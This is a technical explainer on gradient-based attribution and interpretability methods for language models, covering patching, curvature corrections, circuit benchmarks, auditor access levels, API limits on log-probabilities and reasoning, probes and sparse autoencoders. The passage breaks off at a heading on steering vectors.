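# Gradient-based attribution with and without access to a model's internals: what an API can approximate and what it cannot

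## What is gradient-based attribution, and what does an API hide?

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining why a neural network gave a particular output. An *attribution* is a score for how much one input, or one part of the network, contributed to that output. Gradient-based methods get the score by using calculus to estimate how fast the output would change if that input or part changed slightly. Researchers first used these methods widely on image classifiers, where the scores show which pixels push the answer towards or away from a label such as "dog", and later applied them to language models.

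All such methods need the network's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Most people who use the leading language models don't have the weights and instead use an API (application programming interface), a service that takes a request, runs the model on the developer's computers and sends back the result. By sending many requests, an outsider can approximate some, but not all, of what gradients show.

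### One input on its way through a language model

Given the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and from then on it works only with lists of numbers.

The lists pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, one head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model predicts the next word. A feed-forward network, made up of thousands of simple units called neurons, then transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*, or internal representation. They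 change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

After the last layer, the model turns the final list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If "are" scores 4 and "is" scores 2, then "are" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "is". A sampling step draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. An API normally returns only the sampled tokens, and a returned token looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

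### What a gradient is, and why it is cheap

A function's *gradient* is the set of rates at which its output changes when each input changes slightly. Take f(x, y) = x²y at x = 3 and y = 2, where f = 18. The rate for x (the partial derivative) is 2xy = 12, and the rate for y is x² = 9. Raising x by 0.01 should therefore raise f by about 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the actual increase is 0.1202. Raising y by 0.01 instead raises f by 0.09.

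In a language model, the result is whatever number the analyst wants to explain, which for the cabinet sentence could be the score of "are" minus the score of "is". It depends on the embeddings, the activations and the weights. To turn a gradient into an attribution, analysts take its length or multiply it by a chosen change, such as replacing the embedding of "keys" with that of "key". The product estimates how much that change would alter the result, but the estimate can be inaccurate where the function bends sharply.

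One backward pass through the network computes all the partial derivatives of the final score. The forward pass is a chain of simple operations, and the chain rule multiplies their derivatives together. The algorithm, backpropagation, starts at the score and works back towards the input. It reuses the results from later operations, so it visits each operation only once. For a typical step y = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights and g is the gradient of the score with respect to y, the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg and the gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ. The backward pass therefore does two multiplications for each one in the forward pass and takes about twice as much compute, or about the same if the analyst needs only the gradients of the activations. A second score needs a second backward pass.

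The slow alternative is to change each activation slightly, one at a time, and run the model again after each change. A model with 32 layers that stores a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer has about 131 million activations for an input of 1,000 tokens, counting only those lists, and each activation would need its own run. An API user cannot do even this, because an API accepts text, and even the smallest change to a word like "keys" turns it into a different word.

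### Which input, which component, which model

Attribution can be to inputs, internal components or whole models, and papers do not always specify which. For inputs, the question might be whether "keys" or "cabinet" did more to make "are" likely. For components, it might be which attention head carried the information that the subject is plural. When several models work together, it might be how much each one shaped the answer. The word "expert" is ambiguous here because researchers use it both for a piece of one model and for a complete model inside a larger system.

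A mixture-of-experts model is a single model in which some or all layers have a set of parallel sub-networks, called expert networks, in place of the one feed-forward network. A small router sends each token to a few of them. In gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, each layer has 128 expert networks and the router picks four per token. The router and the expert networks are trained together. Each expert network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and could not answer a question by itself. Since the whole model is one computation, gradients run from the final score back into every expert network that the router picked.

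A multi-model system combines complete models, called member models, each of which could answer alone. An orchestrator, which may be a fixed program, a small network or another language model, decides which members handle a request and in what order. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) study a system with ten member models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which they call experts. An encoder turns the first 30 tokens from each member into a list of numbers, and the orchestrator uses the ten lists to compute the probability of selecting each member. The members pass text to each other, and gradients can't flow back through text because sampling a token is a discrete step that can't be differentiated. The gradients in this system therefore run from the orchestrator's selection back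 to the ten lists and no further. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this allows the member models to sit behind APIs, as long as the orchestrator is open.

### Sensitivity, necessity and frequency of use

The same system shows why "importance" needs a definition, since Ghosh and colleagues measure it in three ways.

Their gradient score for member i is ‖∇ log P(i)‖, the length of the gradient of the log-probability of selecting i with respect to the list of numbers that represents i's text. It measures *sensitivity*, or whether a small change in what the member wrote would alter the selection. They also test *necessity*, or whether the output changes when a component is gone, by masking (removing) a member and measuring how far the selection probabilities move. The remaining measure adds up the probabilities with which the other members hand over to a given member. It is a version of routing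 frequency, or how often the system uses that member.

Sensitivity and necessity can lead to opposite conclusions about which inputs matter. Let f(x, y) = min(x, 1) + y² − 2y, with x = 3 and y = 2, so that f = 1. The gradient for x is 0 because the first term is already at its maximum, and the gradient for y is 2, so by sensitivity only y matters. Removing x by setting it to 0 lowers the result to 0, while doing the same to y leaves it at 1, so by necessity only x matters. Real networks also have parts that reach a maximum and parts that cancel or replace one another. Removing a component also requires choosing what to put in its place, and zero, an average value and a value from another input can each give a different result.

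How often a system calls a component is different from how much that component affects the answers. A system might run every answer through a spelling checker that rarely changes a word, and call a medical model once in a thousand requests, when the answer depends entirely on it. A count of calls would rank the checker far above the medical model.

Ghosh and colleagues are not quite consistent about what the gradient score measures. They present it as a way to separate use from "functional necessity", but its formula defines a sensitivity, and they say elsewhere that it captures local sensitivity and not the full causal structure. The score also concerns the orchestrator's selection, so a member could strongly influence that selection and still add nothing to the correctness of the final answer.

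### Levels of access

An outsider's access to the model determines which of these quantities they can measure. The usual terms for levels of access, such as black-box and white-box, come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies them to auditors, who examine AI systems for risks. The paper adds a level called de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

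| Access | What the auditor can observe | What the auditor can change | Attribution that this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The output for each input | The input, including documents and earlier messages | Perturbation tests: edit the input and compare the outputs |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some inside information, such as log-probabilities or routing logs | Usually the input only | Perturbation tests with a finer measure of the effect; counts of routing frequency |
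| De facto white-box | The results of any computation on weights, activations and gradients | Activations and weights, on the developer's machines | Gradients, ablation of components, replacement of activations |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients directly | Everything, on the auditor's own copy | The same, without the developer as go-between |

Grey-box access varies. Casper and colleagues count even some activations as grey-box information, and an auditor who received those could do more than the table's second row suggests. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code and internal test results. An auditor can have this alongside any level of access in the table, but it provides no gradients by itself.

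According to Casper and colleagues, black-box access keeps auditors from studying a system's components separately, which directly affects attribution. If a request is refused, the auditor cannot tell whether the model or a filter in front of it refused. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in audits, ranks black-box access as the weakest access to a trained model, but treats it as the minimum auditors need because it gives evidence about how the actual system behaves. A gradient from a laboratory copy does not give that evidence if the deployed system adds filters and instructions that the copy lacks.

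### What commercial APIs return

Commercial APIs are near the black-box end of the table, and several return less information for their newest models than for older ones.

The clearest case is log-probabilities, which would let an auditor see "are" fall from 99% to 51% after an edit that leaves the word itself in place. As of 10 September 2026, OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, listed an option that returns the log-probability of each token in the answer and of its top alternatives. The strongest models do not support the option. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, developers must leave log-probabilities out of any request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which switches off the model's hidden working before the answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol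 do not. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models as of 22 November.

Google moved in the other direction in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform. Dong wrote that the model's reasoning was no longer a black box, but this is an overstatement, because log-probabilities show how close the alternatives came but not why. Google may since have removed the option from newer models. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no log-probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Another user, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found no field for them in Google's newer interface.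 Both are users' reports, and Google may have made changes since. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered no log-probabilities in its API as of 2025.

None of this is a gradient, and neither is the text of a model's reasoning. That text would show intermediate steps, but hosted models' APIs don't return it. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request (November 2026). Anthropic's undated documentation describes the same policy for Claude, where any text in a "thinking block" is a summary and many models omit even that by default. Both companies report how many tokens the reasoning used, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* (as of 24 September 2026) describes the field that gives Anthropic's count. Callers can't always turn the hidden reasoning off. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that developers can no longer disable thinking in that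 September 2026 model, and Google's undated documentation gives the same restriction for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The full reasoning text is available from models with open weights, such as gpt-oss, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with it.

Hidden reasoning also complicates perturbation tests. Suppose an auditor rewrites one search result and replays the conversation from there to see whether that result swayed the model. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's API removes any stored reasoning that comes after an edited passage. The replay therefore changes both the search result and the reasoning that followed it, and one comparison cannot separate their effects. Dropping the reasoning from both runs would be fairer, but it would test a situation that never occurred. An undated Anthropic support article describes a stricter rule for some accounts,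 under which the API returns an error if anything before a thinking block has changed, unless the caller drops the block.

Randomness is another obstacle, because an auditor can't always control it through an API. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting, which controls how random the sampling is, whenever reasoning is on. Anthropic's undated notes on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also mention sampling values that the API rejects. Comparing one answer before an edit with one answer after it then proves little, so the auditor has to pay for many of each.

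Some APIs have let callers write the opening words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. An auditor can use this to hold the first half of an answer fixed and test what changes the second half. Claude Opus 4.6 no longer allows prefilling, according to *Fix Claude Opus Prefill Not Supported (2026)*, a third-party guide that is a weak source but quotes a specific error message. OpenAI's API lets callers insert messages in the model's name, according to its September 2026 reference page, but these are earlier turns of the conversation, not the start of the current answer.

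An API identifies the model that produced an answer by name at most. Gemini responses include a field for the model version, according to Google's undated reference page *GenerateContentResponse*. At OpenAI, the name in the request can be an alias. According to the company's *Using GPT-6* guide, as it read on 22 October 2026, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. The guide also described a test feature in which one GPT-5.6 instance coordinates several others in parallel and merges their results. A single call may therefore involve several model instances, and the model name does not tell the caller which of them mattered to the answer.

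## How well do gradients show which internal components matter?

When a model's weights are open, the standard way to measure what a component does is activation patching, which compares two inputs that differ in one respect. For the cabinet sentence, these could be "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and the result M could again be the score of "are" minus the score of "is". The analyst runs the model on both sentences and stores the activations, then reruns the first sentence but replaces the output of one attention head with its value from the second. The later layers recompute using the replaced output. If M falls from 2 to 0.5, the effect of patching that head is −1.5.

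The replacement value comes from a real input, so it is a value the head actually produces, whereas zero might not be. The choice of second input also determines what the experiment tests, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods. With "The letters to the cabinet" as the second input, a head that carries only the plural would show no effect, because the subject is plural in both inputs.

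Researchers judge faster methods against the measured effect. They need faster methods because measuring the effect takes a separate run for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a 1,024-token prompt, because they count each neuron once per token.

### From patching to a gradient estimate

Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient. Let a be a component's activation on the first input and a + δ its activation on the second, and write M(a) for the result as a function of that activation alone. Activation patching measures

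M(a + δ) − M(a),

and attribution patching estimates the same quantity as

∇M · δ,

which is the gradient at a multiplied by the change, entry by entry, and summed. Two forward passes supply δ for every component, so with the backward pass a full sweep takes three passes, however many components the model has.

The estimate treats M as a straight line through a. A Taylor expansion shows what it leaves out:

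M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and δᵀHδ measures how strongly M curves in the direction of the change. In the earlier example, f = x²y at x = 3 and y = 2, raising x by 1 increases f from 18 to 32, a change of 14. The gradient predicts 12, and the second-order term, ½ × 4 × 1² = 2, accounts for the rest. The second-order term hardly matters when δ is small, but patching often changes an activation by a large amount.

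### A saturated component

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Suppose M = sigmoid(a) and patching moves a from 6 to 0. M falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The gradient at 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.015 and the component looks negligible. Adding the second-order term changes the estimate to −0.059, which is still less than an eighth of the true effect.

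Swapping the two inputs turns the underestimate into an overestimate. When a is 0, the gradient is 0.25, so the predicted effect of moving a to 6 is 1.5, three times the real effect.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids both errors by adding up gradients along the whole path between the two activations:

∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt = M(a + δ) − M(a).

The two sides are equal by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice the analyst replaces the integral with a sum over a few points. For the sigmoid, gradients at 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6 already give −0.498. Each point requires another forward and backward pass.

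Softmax has the same kind of flat regions. An attention head is in one when it puts nearly all its weight on one token, and an orchestrator is in one when it assigns nearly all the selection probability to one member model.

### Two components that back each other up

Now let M = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), with a = b = 1. The derivative with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, and the derivative with respect to b is 1 − a = 0. Setting either component to 0 leaves M at 1 because the other is enough to keep it there, but setting both to 0 reduces M to 0.

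In this case the gradient estimate is accurate, because patching either component alone has no effect. Exact activation patching misses the pair just as attribution patching does. The missing information is in the mixed second derivative, which is −1 and can't be found by measuring either component alone.

Integrated gradients can find the pair only if the analyst moves both components along the path together, in which case each receives −½. If a moves while b stays at 1, the integral for a is 0. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, distinguish these two calculations, which go by the same name in the literature. Moving one component at a time gives its isolated effect. Moving all of them together takes far less computation, since one path serves for every component, but each score then mixes a component's own effect with its interactions.

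A complete account of which components matter would require testing every combination of them. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that this takes 2ⁿ runs for n components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which makes about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. Testing only the pairs would take 10,296 runs and would miss a group of three heads that can each stand in for the other two.

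### Early tests in real models

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made the first careful comparison of estimates with measurements in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They scored edges, the connections between components, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for little of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which suggests that the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. When the researchers gradually moved the edges with the worst estimates from one activation to the other, M rose steeply at first and then levelled off, as the sigmoid does between 0 and 6.

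Yet the same estimates were good at finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits for three tasks by hand. On two of them, ranking edges by attribution patching recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patching. On the third, one version of ACDC did better. A ranking can succeed with inaccurate estimates as long as the important edges come near the top. The test was also lenient, because it compared the results with hand-made circuits that are themselves imperfect, as Syed and colleagues admit.

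They also describe a case in which the method cannot work. Some analysts measure the effect of patching by the KL divergence, which is how far the new output probabilities are from the model's original ones. Before any patching, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero for every component.

Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of important components that attribution patching misses. It misses the first kind when attention is saturated. An attention head compares lists of numbers called queries and keys, and a softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights. When the softmax is saturated, the gradient for a query or key is close to zero even if patching it would redirect the head's attention entirely. The fix is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes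 less compute than two forward passes.

The second kind of error comes from cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, twenty times too small. The paper's remedy, GradDrop, runs one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, so the two effects no longer cancel in every pass. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

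AtP\* combines the two remedies. In one test on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement for attention components came from the softmax remedy. Kramár and colleagues recommend using AtP\* as a filter, then running exact patching on the components that score highest. They also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

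### Correcting for curvature

AtP\* repairs two known faults. Zhang and Wang want a general way to tell which estimates to distrust, and they build it from the second-order term. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|),

the size of the first omitted term relative to the estimate. A score near 1 means that the omitted term is as large as the estimate itself. In the sigmoid example it is about 3, well above the 0.3 that the authors suggest as a threshold.

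Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate corrects it for curvature. To compute this term, the analyst multiplies the gradient by δ to get a single number, then differentiates that number to get the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Multiplying Hδ by δ gives the curvature, δᵀHδ. This method avoids computing the full Hessian H, which would have almost 17 million entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers.

One correction is not enough for large changes, so Zhang and Wang also divide δ into K equal steps and apply the correction at each step. If the curvature changes smoothly along the path, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K². For the sigmoid, one step gives −0.059, two give −0.338 and five give −0.488.

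They tested this on models from five families, from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Another was to give an end year for a war that was later than its start year, and a third was to recall facts. In the name task, the second input swapped the two people. In the other tasks, it replaced one word or word piece with a random one, which is a less natural change. However, the error also fell by more than half in a smaller check with real swaps, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum".

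Across all attention heads in four of the models, attribution patching had a median error of 4% to 7%, and a single correction reduced that error by 72% to 90%. But most heads have little effect on a given task, and the errors were larger for the heads that matter. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

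| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
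| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too costly |

The correction works very well on the names task in Llama and GPT-2. In Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubles the error on that task because the patch is so large that the second-order term overshoots. Nothing reduces the error much on the factual tasks.

The version of integrated gradients in the table moves one head at a time, so its estimate should approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows. But on the Pythia names task, its error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with thirty-five. More steps should reduce any error caused by curvature along the path, so curvature can't explain this result. The gradients and the patching may have measured slightly different quantities, or there may have been numerical error. Until someone finds the cause, the high errors on factual tasks are weak evidence about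 gradients themselves.

#### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang's main theoretical claim is that the error comes from the rest of the network, not from the patched component. To test this, they looked at the activation function f, which turns a neuron's input z into its output. They compared its second derivative, f″(z), with the second derivative of M with respect to z through the whole network. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting estimates with f″(z) produced errors above 750%.

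This comparison is less telling than it looks. By the chain rule, the curvature of M with respect to z is

f″(z) · M′ + f′(z)² · M″,

where M′ and M″ are the first and second derivatives of M with respect to the neuron's output. The local correction that Zhang and Wang tested uses f″(z) without the factor M′. It would have the wrong scale, and often the wrong sign, even if the neuron's own curve caused all of the error.

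For neurons, Zhang and Wang's own data are evidence against their claim that the error arises downstream. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same effect on the model as patching it just after, so the two estimates differ only in whether the gradient has to approximate that function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it, over the same number of measurements. Most of the error for neurons therefore comes from approximating the activation function, and an analyst can avoid it without extra computation by estimating after the function. The claim is sound for attention heads, which Zhang and Wang patch at the output.

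#### What the correction costs and what it changes

On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, computing integrated gradients separately for each head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. A single task takes about 25 days on one graphics processor. Zhang and Wang put the time for the one-step correction at 2.4 to 28.7 hours for models of this size.

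To reduce computation, the appendix describes computing a single Hessian-vector product for all components together and then reading off each component's share. That share includes the component's interactions with all the others, so it is not the correction to the isolated effect that the theory describes. In the example of the two backups, each component's share would be −½, although its isolated effect is 0. An analyst looking for redundancy might still find this share useful.

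The reliability score catches most bad estimates but also flags many that are not as bad. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patching effects. Correcting only the flagged components can save a lot of computation. On the GPT-2 names task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. The score is undefined where a function is completely flat, as min(x, 1) is at x = 3, because the gradient and the curvature are both zero.

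For most purposes, the correction mainly affects which heads make it into the top of the ranking. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated its effect at 0.17 instead of the measured 0.77. The correction moved it up to 12th. But attribution patching had already found 19 of the top 20 heads without the correction. The order of the full list hardly changed on any task. Its Kendall correlation with the measured order ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, meaning that between 68% and 86% of all pairs of heads were in the right order.

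### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

Measuring one component exactly also shows how wrong its estimate was, and that error can indicate how wrong other estimates are. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use these errors instead of curvature. They found that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction. They patch a small sample of components with both high and low estimates, take the median error, and add it to every unchecked estimate. They use the rest of the budget to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates.

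On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The gain is modest, as one might expect from applying a single shift to thousands of neurons.

The method works better for average effects over many prompts of one kind. The error in a component's estimated effect tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so Zhang and colleagues learn a separate correction for each component from a set of calibration prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any exact measurement on the prompts under study. Using the calibration measurements directly as the averages was 6 to 15 times worse. Zhang and colleagues project that the calibration will save as much computation as it uses within a few thousand prompts. A new kind of task would need its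 own calibration, and the corrected scores still describe components one at a time.

### Finding a whole circuit

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests groups of components together. An attribution method ranks the edges of a model. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked edges, from 0.1% of them up to all of them, and patches everything else with activations from a second input. If the kept edges really are the circuit, the model should behave almost as before. For a circuit C, the faithfulness score is

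f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the gap between the scores of the two competing answers, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything patched. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's gap.

Mueller and colleagues turn this into two measures. CPR is the area under the curve of f as the circuit grows, so it is higher when the circuit includes components that push towards the right answer. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so it also counts components that push the other way. A lower CMD is better. The table shows CMD for two small models, where exact patching of every edge was computationally feasible.

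| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, all edges together | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients along a joint path was the best method they tried, on average over all models and tasks. Exact patching was much worse on Qwen, even though the gradient methods exist to approximate it. They offer two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The second reason fits the example of the two backups, where only moving both components together revealed them. But a method that considered many edges at once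 was not the best either, so interactions between edges probably don't fully explain the result.

Zhang and Wang tested their five-step correction on six of MIB's model-task combinations. It beat integrated gradients on both measures, CPR and CMD, in five of them. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on the names task, other methods beat it on both measures.

#### Changing the rules of backpropagation

Some researchers change how the gradient flows backwards, which still takes about one backward pass. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces ordinary derivatives at certain operations with other coefficients, chosen to divide credit for the output more sensibly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies RelP both to single neurons and to MIB's much larger components, so its MIB results are a coarser test than its neuron results.

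One form of the redundancy problem occurs in the attention softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering the attention to one raises the attention to the other, so the head's output stays the same and the gradient for each attention score is zero, which underestimates the scores' importance. GIM, the method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), reduces this underestimation by changing the backward pass through the softmax.

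GIM's performance depends on the measure. In a 20-prompt comparison on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that it lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, compared with 2.9% for AtP\*. For the five most important heads, however, it was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They point out that its designers wanted it to find faithful circuits, which a method can do even if its scores for individual heads are inaccurate.

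#### Training a ranking

MAttr learns a ranking of components directly instead of estimating each component's effect separately. As of September 2026, Arora and colleagues report that their method ranks first on the official MIB leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Each component starts with a score of zero. At every training step, the method draws a random budget k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Each component's activation becomes a mixture of its normal value and its value on the second input, in proportion to its weight. Backpropagation then adjusts the scores so that the mixed model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, one training run yields a ranking that works for circuits of every size.

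Mixing many components at once lets the gradient detect backups. With a and b both at one half in the earlier example, the derivative for each is ½ instead of 0. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single training step, MAttr's expected scores match those of the older method, integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift and a weighting of the path. Training beyond that step distinguishes MAttr from integrated gradients.

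Its lead on the leaderboard needs qualification. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so an average CPR of 5.6 means that the chosen circuits separate the two answers far more strongly than the full model does. This comes from keeping the helpful components and patching the harmful ones, and it poorly describes how the model normally works. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR is unbounded and add a second measure, which rewards small circuits that still give the right answer. MAttr with its standard settings beats integrated gradients on this measure for some types of component and comes close behind for others.

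### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients owes much of its reputation to its mathematical properties. It is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the total change in the output, and linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, a method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result also covers SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

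A one-variable example shows part of the reason. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so the attribution must be 1 in both cases by completeness. But a small increase from x = 1 raises f, whose slope there is 1, and lowers g, whose slope is −1. An analyst can predict this difference from the plain gradient but not from the attribution.

The theorem is about inputs, but the activations of one layer are the inputs to the rest of the network, so the same concern applies to components. Integrated gradients still gives the exact effect of patching a single component, because it measures the full change from one activation to the other. The theorem concerns other questions, such as what a small change would do or whether the model relies on a misleading feature. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that analysts should define the question first, and that running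 the model many times can then outperform more complex attribution methods. An API user can follow that advice for inputs, but not for internal components.

Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to MAttr, because it uses scores only for ranking and they need not sum to a particular total. More importantly, MAttr directly optimises a stated goal, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. The reply is fair, but the theorem still applies to integrated gradients, and MAttr's rankings depend on the loss and input pairs the analyst chooses. A ranking trained to preserve the choice between "are" and "is" may not help predict how the model will respond to a different change in the sentence.

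## What do methods that read internal representations add?

Gradients and patching measure how much a component affects an output, but they don't identify the information it holds. If patching one attention head changes the model's prediction from "are" to "is", the head might carry whether the subject is singular or plural, the word "keys" or something else. Four methods for identifying this information work directly with the activations.

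### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as its input. To build one for plural subjects, an analyst collects a few hundred sentence openings and labels each as singular or plural. The analyst then runs the model on them and stores the activation a at one layer, usually at the last token. Logistic regression finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that

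p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

is close to 1 for plural subjects and close to 0 for singular ones. The last step is to test the probe on new sentences. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a random plural example than to a random singular one, so guessing scores 0.5.

A linear probe requires labelled text and read access to activations, but not gradients through the model or the ability to modify its internals. A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activation's values separates the two classes, at least in text like the test text. The probe may still be relying on something that correlates with the label, such as sentence length.

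### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for recurring patterns in activations without labels. An SAE is a small network that an analyst trains on activations from a large body of text. In its simplest form it computes

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁) and â = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises ‖a − â‖², the reconstruction error, plus a penalty on the entries of f, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Each column of W₂ becomes an entry in a dictionary, and the SAE rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries. A person or a language model then labels an entry by reading the passages on which it is most active. A positive result establishes that the activations contain a pattern that appears on, say, mentions of living rooms. The label itself is a guess from examples.

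If dictionary entries correspond to the model's own concepts, probes should work better on them than on raw activations, especially when labels are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, it built SAE probes by fitting a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 entries whose average values differed most between the two classes. It compared these with five standard methods applied to raw activations, using validation data to choose a method for each task. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. Including them brought no average gain with fewer examples, down to two, or with unbalanced classes. When the training data contained wrong labels,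 SAE probes did no better than logistic regression on raw activations.

This is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept that an analyst can already label. It is weaker evidence against using them for exploration, because without labels there is no probe to compare them with.

### Steering vectors

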